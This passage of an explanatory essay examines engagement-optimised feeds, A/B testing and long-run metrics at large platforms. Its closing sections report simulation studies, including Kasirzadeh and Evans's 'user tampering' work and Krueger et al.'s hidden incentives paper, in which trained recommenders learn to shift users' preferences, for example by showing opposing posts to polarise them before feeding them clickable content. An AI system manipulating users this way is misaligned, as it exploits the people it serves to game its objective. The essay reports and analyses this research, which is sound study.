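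The other half of Narayanan's argument is easier to see with numbers. Suppose users like 1% of posts overall, and a model can do no more than sort posts into two equal groups, one with a like rate of 1.5% and the other with 0.5%. Its predictions are terrible by ordinary standards. Even in the better group, 98.5% of posts get no like. Its log loss is only 2.4% lower than that of a model that answers 1% every time. On the R² scale of the Fragile Families Challenge, it scores

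$$R^2=\frac{0.005^2}{0.01\times0.99}\approx0.0025$$

which is about a twentieth of what the best teams managed for evictions. But a platform that shows only posts from the better group gets 50% more likes, from a model that can hardly tell one display from another.

The eviction forecasts were more accurate than the feed's predictions but much less useful, because X can choose which posts to show. A social worker with a list of families cannot swap one family for another with better prospects. X picks 35 posts from a few thousand candidates and can discard the rest, so predictions only slightly better than chance are enough, and X benefits from them again at every refresh.

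The example compares the model with posts in random order, which is a weak baseline. The gain would be smaller over a plain list of recent posts from followed accounts, because that list already reflects what the user likes. Counting likes also doesn't measure whether the ranking changes what people think. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that a randomized experiment with nearly 5,000 X users found some effect on political opinions.

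### What users say they want

Researchers have twice compared the posts this kind of ranking promotes with what users say about themselves or the posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the tweets at the top of each user's algorithmic feed and the tweets a chronological feed would have shown, then asked the user what they thought of both sets.

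Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. It did worst on politics, the subject that draws replies most easily, where people did not prefer its choices. Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and more of them attacked the other side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

A newer study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), looked at people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, then rated the posts in each user's For You feed and Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts the user has chosen. X was more likely to amplify posts into the For You feed if they clashed with the user's values than if they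 matched them.

Part of this gap may arise because people follow accounts they agree with, so almost any feed that adds strangers will match their values less well. But Epstein and colleagues also found that users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. This fits the calculation for the two posts above, since a feed that gives replies a large weight will favour posts people argue with. X also showed more rage bait to people who called themselves Democrats, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), though the reason is unclear.

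X's feed can promote infuriating posts even if X doesn't want angry users. A model trained on log loss will correctly learn that a certain user replies to such posts, but the ranking formula then mistakenly counts the reply as a sign that the user would like more of them. Moehring and colleagues add that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, so a team that finds such a mistake may have little reason to fix it if the fix lowers usage that quarter.

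X has nevertheless tried some corrections, including the larger penalty for "not interested." In November it also added labels, at first switched off, for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Mick reports that the system began looking up these labels in early December when it builds a feed. X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is already in force but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. Both corrections depend on signals the system can collect. If a user reads an infuriating thread to the end, replies and later regrets it, the system receives no signal of that regret.

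The obvious alternative is to rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues tried this on their data, anger and hostility towards the other side fell, but the feed risked becoming more of an echo chamber. Epstein's group built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values, and Epstein worries that it could have the same effect. Survey answers can also be inaccurate, since people may describe the person they would like to be.

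Survey answers are scarce. X's code reserves the 12th place in the feed for an occasional survey, but someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day will answer very few surveys. To rank by stated preference, a platform would have to train a model to predict the answers people would have given, and for most users it would have little data except their clicks.

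## A/B tests at Facebook and Google: short-run gains and long-run results

Large platforms usually use A/B tests to decide on changes such as X's larger penalties for "not interested". An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. One group might keep the old penalty while the other gets a larger one. After a week or two, the company compares the groups on a metric such as visits per user and usually keeps the version that did better.

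The recommender adjusts to users' responses in one loop, and A/B tests select among designs for the recommender in a slower one. Neither loop requires anyone to understand users well, which matters because the companies' staff are bad at guessing what will work. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. At Google, about 10% of tests led to a change in the business.

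Platforms make up for this by running many tests. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered what experts from 15 platforms know about such tests. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year, and most last two weeks or less.

### How many users a test needs

Two groups of users never behave identically, even if they get the same version. A test has to be large enough to distinguish the effect of a change from this noise. The usual rule for the number of users in each group is

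$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the metric across users and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect.

The 16 comes from two conventions, as *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) explains. The company accepts a 5% chance of seeing an effect where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/*n*). Meeting both conventions requires δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or about 16σ²/δ².

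Suppose 5% of users click on something, and the company wants to detect a relative change of 1%, from 5% to 5.05%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 here, so

$$n\approx\frac{16\times0.0475}{0.0005^2}\approx 3{,}040{,}000$$

| Relative change in a 5% click rate | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 3 million |
| 0.3% | 34 million |
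| 0.1% | 304 million |

Most real improvements belong near the bottom of the table. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) puts typical effects below 1%, and effects at Microsoft's search engine Bing rarely exceed 0.3%. Facebook has enough users to detect effects that small, but a shop that tests a change on 10,000 visitors can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more.

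Small tests can also greatly overestimate effects. One published experiment, based on 919 website visits, found that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated it on three sites, each with 1.9 to 2.9 million users. Their estimates were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

Small gains add up, though. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search results over a year and a half together raised the conversion rate by 6%. The average successful test added 0.3%, which implies that about 20 of the 250 succeeded. Airbnb didn't need to know in advance which tests would succeed, and it never learned which users they influenced. When a click rate rises from 5% to 5.05%, there is one extra click per 2,000 users, and the data don't identify the user who made it.

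### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company feared they would eventually leave. In January 2018, it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

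Staff built the new metric in little over a month, according to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN Business, reports that staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Staff also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts people would then write.

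The resulting points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. Facebook multiplied these points by a number for the closeness of the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment could count as significant if it had about five different words, so an insult could qualify. A significant comment between strangers earned 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value.

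Facebook ran three tests before the launch and more in August 2018. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an investigation for the Wall Street Journal, report that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. (The documents disagree about time. The Journal reports that time on the platform fell, while a 2019 note quoted by CNN lists time in the News Feed among the metrics that rose.)

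The gains were uneven, and some didn't last. By April 2018, the new metric was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that pursuing the metric no longer increased visits. Surveys in the summer of 2018 had already found that many users thought their feeds had got worse.

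Publishers adapted too. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that divisive posts did well while news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. According to an internal Facebook memo from November 2018, links with more negative comments got more clicks at BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers.

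Political parties gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. But parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their attack ads. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages also rose by 43% over 15 months, but this is hard to interpret because those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence.

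Facebook would have missed most of this even with a perfectly run A/B test. While a new formula applies to a small share of users, a party's posts still reach mostly people with the old one, so the party has no reason to write differently. That changes after the launch, when every reader has the new formula. The test therefore measures how readers respond to existing posts, not what people will post once the rewards change. In Millner and Heyen's decision model, this is the case where the target reacts to the decision-maker.

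### Taking the points back

Facebook's staff proposed fixes within about a year. One was to remove a rule that raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, describes a month-long test that would remove this rule and make other changes for a few percent of users in countries at risk of violence. In spring 2020, Facebook cut back the rule for posts about politics and health. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But by her account, he would not launch the change if it came with "a material tradeoff" in meaningful social interactions.

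Facebook cut the points for an angry emoji from 5 to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. If so, Facebook could have made this correction years earlier without loss. An employee had asked about the risk of rewarding controversy, which Facebook could have tested.

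In August 2021, Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It made the change global in July 2022 and revised its approach to political content again in January 2025, according to *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a log that the company kept updating.

Facebook disputes much of the story. It told CNN that the 2018 change was no "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had always counted. Its spokesman told the Journal that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* of quoting selectively from leaked material, but he didn't discuss the 2018 metric. The spokesman's point is fair, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that the metric rewarded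 hostile posts. Facebook's later changes suggest that its own staff believed it did.

### Ads that people learn to ignore

Google had a simpler problem with the ads on its search pages and measured it much better. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads gradually stop clicking on ads at all, which Google calls ads blindness.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why they couldn't measure how extra ads change users' habits by running an ordinary A/B test for longer. The immediate effect of extra ads is much larger than the change in habits, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the system. To isolate the change in habits, they had to compare people who were seeing the same ads but had different histories.

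They first did this by ending the test and showing both groups the same ads. If the group that had seen extra ads for three months now clicked less than the other group, the difference must have come from those three months. This method worked, but it gave a result only after the test was over.

So they added another group, which they drew afresh from ordinary users every day. These users saw the extra ads for that day only. On any given day, Google could compare them with the people who had been seeing the extra ads since the start. Both groups had the same ads in front of them, so any difference in clicking reflected what the long-exposed group had learned. (Google followed browser cookies, which are an imperfect stand-in for people.)

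In ten such comparisons, covering different changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved smoothly towards a new level. It roughly followed the curve

$$L(t)=L_\infty\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)$$

where *L*(*t*) is the learned change after time *t*, *L*∞ is the final change, and *k* is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten cases.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how a change can raise revenue in a short test but lower it in the long run. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 10% at first, but users eventually click 15% less on each ad, with half of that drop happening in the first month.

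| Time since the extra ads began | Learned change in clicking | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +10% |
| 2 weeks | −4% | +5% |
| 1 month | −8% | +2% |
| 2 months | −11% | −2% |
| 3 months | −13% | −4% |
| Long run | −15% | −6.5% |

A two-week test would recommend the extra ads, and from about the sixth week they would bring in less money than before.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked drove the learning. Google could measure quality right away, so it could estimate the long-run effect of many changes without waiting three months each time. In 2011, it changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and says this was good for users and the business.

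All of these measurements were averages over large groups. Google never had to predict when a particular person would get tired of ads.

### When the first weeks mislead

Facebook found the same pattern with notifications. It sent some users only a few of the most relevant ones, and they initially spent less time on Facebook. After a year, they were spending more time there than users who still received every notification. Sigerson and colleagues list several other reversals.

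| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removes some penalties for clickbait and other poor content | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
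| Bing deliberately worsens its search results | More searches per task | Fewer visits |

In the Bing case, people searched more because they weren't finding what they wanted, so maximizing searches would have led Bing to give bad answers. Kohavi and Longbotham therefore recommend judging a search engine by how often people come back.

Notifications also show the difference between predicting a click and causing one. Suppose Ann opens Instagram on 90% of days without a notification and 91% with one, while Ben opens it on 10% of days without one and 20% with one. A click-through model may rank Ann higher because she is more likely to click, but notifying Ben is more effective because it raises his chance of opening the app by 10 percentage points rather than 1. Meta (2022) reports that when Instagram began to target notifications by their estimated effect, it sent substantially fewer and engagement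 did not decline.

But reversals are rare. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week decision matched the two-month decision 95% of the time. Microsoft found no test in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought the published literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories.

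I would give the Netflix figure less weight than it seems to deserve. Two months is too short to catch reversals like Facebook's, which took up to a year in one case and up to two in the other. Teams also tend to end tests early when the effect is very large in either direction, so long tests cover an unrepresentative set of changes. The reversals also cluster around content quality, which matters more to users than details such as button colour.

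An effect can grow over time without changing sign. On the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of ads was more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Changes to a social media feed can take about a month to reach half of their eventual effect on the number of daily users. If that growth follows Google's curve, only about 15% of the effect has appeared by day seven. By the sample-size rule, detecting 15% of an effect takes about 45 times as many users as detecting all of it, so only a platform with enough users can detect a slow effect early.

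### Holdouts and proxy metrics

Platforms have several ways to look beyond two weeks. The most direct is a holdout, a group of users who do not receive new features for months or years. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes one at Facebook that stays out of every test, so that the company can measure the combined effect of many changes. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four levels at which platforms pursue goals:

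| Level | Typical measure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a post | Predicted chance of a click | One display |
| Launching a feature | Change in clicks or posts viewed | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Judging a team | Difference from a holdout in daily users | 6 to 12 months |
| Running the company | Daily users, revenue | Quarters and years |

Holdouts are slow and expensive, so platforms also use proxy metrics, quickly measured quantities that stand in for the slower outcome. A company can look at past tests that ran for a long time and fit a formula such as

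$$\Delta_{\text{long}}\approx\beta_1\Delta_1+\beta_2\Delta_2+\dots$$

Here Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the short-run effects of a change on the proxies, and Δ_long is its long-run effect on the outcome. The company needs at least as many long tests as there are proxies, and few companies have enough. The simplest proxy is the short-run effect on the outcome itself, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor. Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to find a better one.

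Chance alone can make a short-term metric look like a good proxy for a long-term outcome. If a company ran a hundred tests of changes that do nothing, some tests would happen to have more heavy users in one group. Those users would click more this week and also visit more in six months. Across the tests, extra clicks would appear to cause later visits, although none of the changes had any effect. One remedy is to split each test's users at random and measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other.

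Usage data collected without experiments is even less reliable. Kohavi and Longbotham mention that people who see more error messages in Microsoft's Office 365 are less likely to cancel it. Heavy users see more errors and also have more reason to stay, so adding errors would not reduce cancellations. A 21-month experiment at Pandora showed that estimates of ads' long-run effect based on such data sometimes got the direction wrong.

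A good proxy can also stop predicting long-run results once a company optimizes for it. Suppose that in past tests, people who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, but this would do little to raise activity on day 60.

The two loops can also interfere with each other, because the recommender keeps learning during a test. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed some users videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the week of the campaign, and use stayed higher for weeks after the videos stopped. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which had learned from the responses that many of these users liked celebrity videos and kept recommending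 such videos.

### Longer rewards at YouTube

A platform can also design the recommender itself to aim for longer-term results. YouTube partly did this in 2012, when it began to count watch time instead of maximizing clicks alone. Clicks fell at first, but viewers came back more in the long run. YouTube has also trained a model on survey answers to predict how satisfied every viewer would be, including those who never answer a survey.

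In 2019, researchers at Google published two systems for YouTube based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. One of them, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value *Q* of a user in state *s* choosing video *i*:

$$Q(s,i)\approx r+\gamma\,V(s')$$

where *r* is the immediate engagement, *s'* is the user's state afterwards, *V* is the estimated value of that state, and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The value of showing a whole set of videos *A* is then

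$$Q(s,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid s,A)\,Q(s,i)$$

Like an ordinary ranker, SlateQ uses the click prediction *P*, but it multiplies *P* by a long-term value instead of an immediate one. Suppose a clickbait video earns 4 minutes of viewing and leaves the user in a state worth 5 more, while a documentary earns 3 minutes and leads to a state worth 10. A ranker that counts only immediate viewing would choose the clickbait. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the clickbait is worth 8.5 minutes and the documentary 12, so SlateQ would choose the documentary.

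SlateQ corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next state, so information about later rewards passes back to earlier states one step at a time, without a forecast of a whole month of viewing at once. This requires similar states to recur across many users, and it yields an average value for users in each state. Training this way could also reward a recommender for changing what its users like, which training on immediate rewards alone does not.

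This approach has not replaced short tests. In 2026, the experts from 15 platforms said the dominant practice was still to run short experiments and extrapolate from them. As of December 2026, X's published ranking formula still scores each post separately by adding up the predicted reactions to it.

### Feedback with a three-month delay

Platforms' spending on long tests is good evidence that short-run steering isn't enough. With only two-week tests, Google would have kept too many ads on its mobile pages and Facebook would have kept sending too many notifications, leaving both with less of what they wanted. A system that responds only to immediate results can keep moving in the wrong direction, however quickly it updates.

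But the remedy was mostly slower feedback. Google waited to see how large groups of people behaved after three months, then adjusted. A delay that long would ruin control of a chaotic system, where errors keep growing between corrections. The average willingness of Google's users to click instead settled at a new level at a predictable rate, so a measurement from last quarter was still useful. Proxy metrics do involve a long forecast, but only of the average effect of a change, and they work because the new change resembles earlier ones whose long-run effects were measured.

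Slow correction works less well when other people adapt during the delay. Facebook could set the points for angry reactions to zero overnight, but by then publishers and political parties had spent more than two years learning what worked. Slow correction also fixes only what the company measures and will sacrifice other goals to improve. Facebook's tests guarded against losses in comments and daily users, but protecting the tone of political debate depended on staff raising the issue and on executives, who could decline to act.

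Beliefs are even harder to correct in this way. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely affect satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. That could mean the effects are tiny, or that the tests are too short and too small. Companies need surveys to measure attitudes, and few users answer them. If half of users agree with a statement, a test with 10,000 answers in each group can reliably detect only shifts of about two percentage points or more. A ranking change that moved opinion by half a point would go unnoticed, and so would a series of such changes if the company tested each one separately.

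## Simulated recommenders that change their users' preferences

In a simulation, unlike in an A/B test, the researcher can look up each user's opinion. Several groups have built simulated users whose tastes change with what they see, and tested how different recommenders affect them. Much of this work responds to a claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

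### What Russell's claim requires

Russell argued in 2019 that a system built to maximize clicks can change users, as well as learn what they like, so that they become more predictable and therefore easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, connect this worry to recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, which could favour a post for its effect on what the user will want later.

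Predictability alone doesn't help the platform, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Suppose a user clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing ones. The feed gets a 50% click rate whichever it shows. If the user's tastes change so that they click on 90% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, the feed can get a 90% click rate by showing only left-wing posts.

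The claim holds only if what a feed shows changes what people like, some of the tastes it can produce lead to more clicks than the ones people started with, and training rewards the system for those later clicks.

In a 2021 forum discussion, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, one commenter thought it didn't matter whether a model radicalizes people "intentionally" if changing them is a good way to do well in training. Another proposed testing whether training would still produce a system that shows extreme political content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. If it would, the system must be showing the content for some other reason. This test requires a simulation, because nobody can switch off the content's effect on predictability in real people.

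### One reader, two kinds of article

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, built a model small enough to run by hand. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes it as one of the first to include both halves of the loop. A single reader has an opinion *o* between −1 and 1 on one issue, and every article takes one of two positions, *p* = +1 or *p* = −1. After each article, the opinion becomes

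$$o_{t+1}=\alpha\,o_0+\beta\,o_t+\gamma\,p_t,\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

The weight α pulls the reader back to the opinion they started with, β keeps them near their current opinion, and γ moves them towards the article. They click with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,o_t\,p_t$$

so they prefer articles they agree with. The recommender shows one article of each kind, then keeps a running click rate for each position. It shows the position with the higher rate 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, in order to keep learning. It is myopic, since it has no estimate of the reader's opinion and no forecast.

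The table shows a reader who starts at 0.30, with α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15, values that Rossi and colleagues use. The reader happens to click on the first article and ignore the second, so the recommender then favours +1.

| Article | Position | Opinion before | Chance of a click | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.30 | 65% | 0.41 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.41 | 30% | 0.18 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.32 |
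| 4 | +1 | 0.32 | 66% | 0.42 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.42 | 71% | 0.49 |
| 6 | +1 | 0.49 | 74% | 0.54 |
| 7 | +1 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.57 |

If the recommender keeps favouring +1, the reader's opinion settles around 0.60 and the click rate around 77%. If coin flips chose the articles, the opinion would settle at 0.15 and the click rate at 50%. If the reader's opinion had stayed fixed at 0.30, the recommender's click rate would have been 63.5%. So half of its gain over coin flips comes from learning what the reader likes and half from the change in the reader's opinion, which was not its objective.

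It doesn't always find the better outcome, either. About 13% of the time, this reader ignores the +1 article and clicks on the −1 article, and the recommender starts out favouring −1. If it continues, the opinion settles around −0.30 and the click rate at only 63.5%. A mildly favourable reader has become mildly opposed, and the site gets fewer clicks than it could have had. According to the model's equations, both endings are possible for any reader whose starting opinion satisfies

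$$|o_0|<\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}(1-2\varepsilon)$$

where ε is the 5% share of articles from the less successful side. With these weights the limit is 0.9, which covers almost everyone. As in the Music Lab, early luck can decide the result.

More variety reduces the drift but also reduces clicks. If the recommender shows the other side 15% of the time, the favourable reader settles at 0.50 instead of 0.60, and the click rate falls from 77% to 67.5%.

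The change would also fade if the site switched to choosing articles by coin flip. The reader's average distance from 0.15 would shrink by 30% with each article, leaving only 3% of the shift after ten articles. A true preference shift would require the starting opinion to move, and the model keeps that fixed.

Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out friends and every other influence on the reader besides the recommender. They also assume that a headline influences the reader even without a click.

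### A platform that counts the whole future

At the opposite extreme from this myopic recommender is a platform that knows everyone's opinion exactly and plans over an unlimited future. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, studied such a platform, with many users who influence each other on several topics. The platform wants engagement but also pays penalties for polarization and for strong recommendations. For one user and one topic, the cost it minimizes at each moment has the form

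$$-w\,xu+q\,x^2+r\,u^2$$

Here *x* is the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and *u* is the position that the platform recommends. The weight *w* rewards agreement between the two, *q* penalizes extreme opinions, and *r* penalizes strong recommendations. Completing the square gives

$$r\left(u-\frac{w}{2r}x\right)^2+\left(q-\frac{w^2}{4r}\right)x^2$$

If the penalty *q* is greater than *w*²/4*r*, where *w* is the engagement weight, an extreme opinion always leaves the platform worse off, and Mariano and Frasca show that the best policy keeps opinions stable. The threshold grows with the square of *w*, so a platform that doubles the engagement weight needs four times the penalty to exceed it.

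A simplified version of one of their examples shows what can happen at the boundary. Let *w* = 6, *q* = 9 and *r* = 1, which makes the cost exactly (*u* − 3*x*)². Suppose the user's opinion changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-2x+u$$

so that it returns to neutral if the platform recommends neutral content. The platform achieves a perfect score by always recommending a position three times as extreme as the user's own. The opinion then grows at the rate *x*, which multiplies it by 2.7 in every unit of time. If *q* rises only from 9 to 9.1, the best recommendation drops to about 0.95*x* and the opinion shrinks towards neutral. If *q* falls to 8.9, the platform's score improves without limit as the opinion becomes more extreme.

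Another of their examples has no optimal policy, because the platform can get arbitrarily close to the best possible score without reaching it. This can happen if, say, every policy would score better with a slower return to neutral.

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) adds a penalty for recommending positions far from the user's own and finds five ways the design can still fail. In one of them, a growing opinion doesn't affect the objective, so the optimal policy ignores it. A third paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), stays within the condition's safe range and designs stable policies that don't require every user's opinion for each recommendation.

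The unlimited growth is partly an artefact, because the model puts no cap on opinions or on how extreme a recommendation can be. In Rossi's model, the reader's opinion can never go beyond 1. A real feed would soon run out of articles three times as extreme as its users. Breaking the condition also makes failure possible but not certain. Even so, in a real feed, a penalty for polarization would protect users only if it were large enough compared with the reward for engagement.

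### Myopic learners that act for the future

If planning ahead gives a recommender an incentive to change its users, rewarding it only for immediate results might remove that incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether it does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes, such as a change in what its users click on.

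They used a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore always defect, and simple myopic learners did.

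Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own training was still myopic. But learners that happened to cooperate earned more reward over time, so the outer loop copied them, and in large populations cooperation often became dominant.

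One myopic method failed even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although its weight on future rewards was zero. It tended to repeat its actions, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It then wrongly credited the current action with a reward that came from the previous one.

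Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with several types of user. The system predicted what each visitor would click on and used that prediction to choose the top article. Showing an article to a visitor always increased that user type's interest in its topic. User types that liked the top article visited more often, and the others visited less.

Interests and the mix of users changed even under ordinary training, because the researchers had built these effects in. With an outer loop of 20 learners, predictions improved faster, and interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

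A/B testing is also an outer loop. If a version changes its users during a two-week test and they click more as a result, those clicks count toward its results. The company's process for choosing models can therefore favor versions that change users, even if the ranking model is entirely myopic.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each one inherited the results of another's choices. In the games, this nearly eliminated cooperation, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work well on the simulated news site. Google's study of ads used a related idea when it redrew one group of users every day, so that the results for the version being tested would not reflect its effects on the previous day's users.

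### Showing people posts they dislike

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that does count future clicks. They call it *user tampering* when such a system can score higher on its objective by influencing users' preferences and can learn to do so. A system exploits user tampering if it makes recommendations that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is close to the test the forum commenter proposed.

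In one simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, they become more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a maximum of 75%. Likewise, left-wing posts make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing posts. Centrists don't react. This rule draws on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

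Researchers trained a Q-learning recommender on five kinds of simulated user, with each future click counting 99.9% as much as the one before. In about the first quarter of a session, the recommender identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the other side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side and got clicks. It used the same strategy on new users with different preferences. It could not polarize centrists, so it showed them what they liked.

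A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.2 (an invented figure). Four such posts raise it from 40% to the maximum of 75%. The recommender can expect 0.4 clicks from those four posts and 19.5 from the 26 left-wing posts that follow, or 19.9 in total. Showing 30 left-wing posts instead would give 12.

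A myopic recommender that knew this user's tastes would never show a right-wing post, because 10% is less than 40%. Myopia therefore removes the strategy in this simulation, although it did not prevent the drift in Rossi's model, because the simulated users differ. Rossi's reader moves towards whatever the site shows, so showing the article most likely to get a click today also makes similar articles more likely to be clicked tomorrow. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender has to give up clicks at first to change the user's preferences, and only a system that counts later rewards will do that.

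The sacrifice gained surprisingly little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a simple one that chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with the source that had the best click rate. The simple recommender earned similar rewards, perhaps partly because some of its random posts would also have polarized users by chance. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing strategy.

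### Comparing a shift with what would have happened anyway

People's tastes change without any recommender, so a designer needs some way to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, proposed one. They represent the user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u*ₜ and the chosen item as a vector *x*ₜ, so engagement is the dot product of the two. Then they calculate how much the user would have valued the same items with different preferences:

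$$\sum_t x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}$$

The "safe" preferences are either the user's initial preferences or those the user would have developed with a random feed. If the user likes the recommended items now but would have disliked them under the safe preferences, the recommender has probably changed the user's preferences a great deal.

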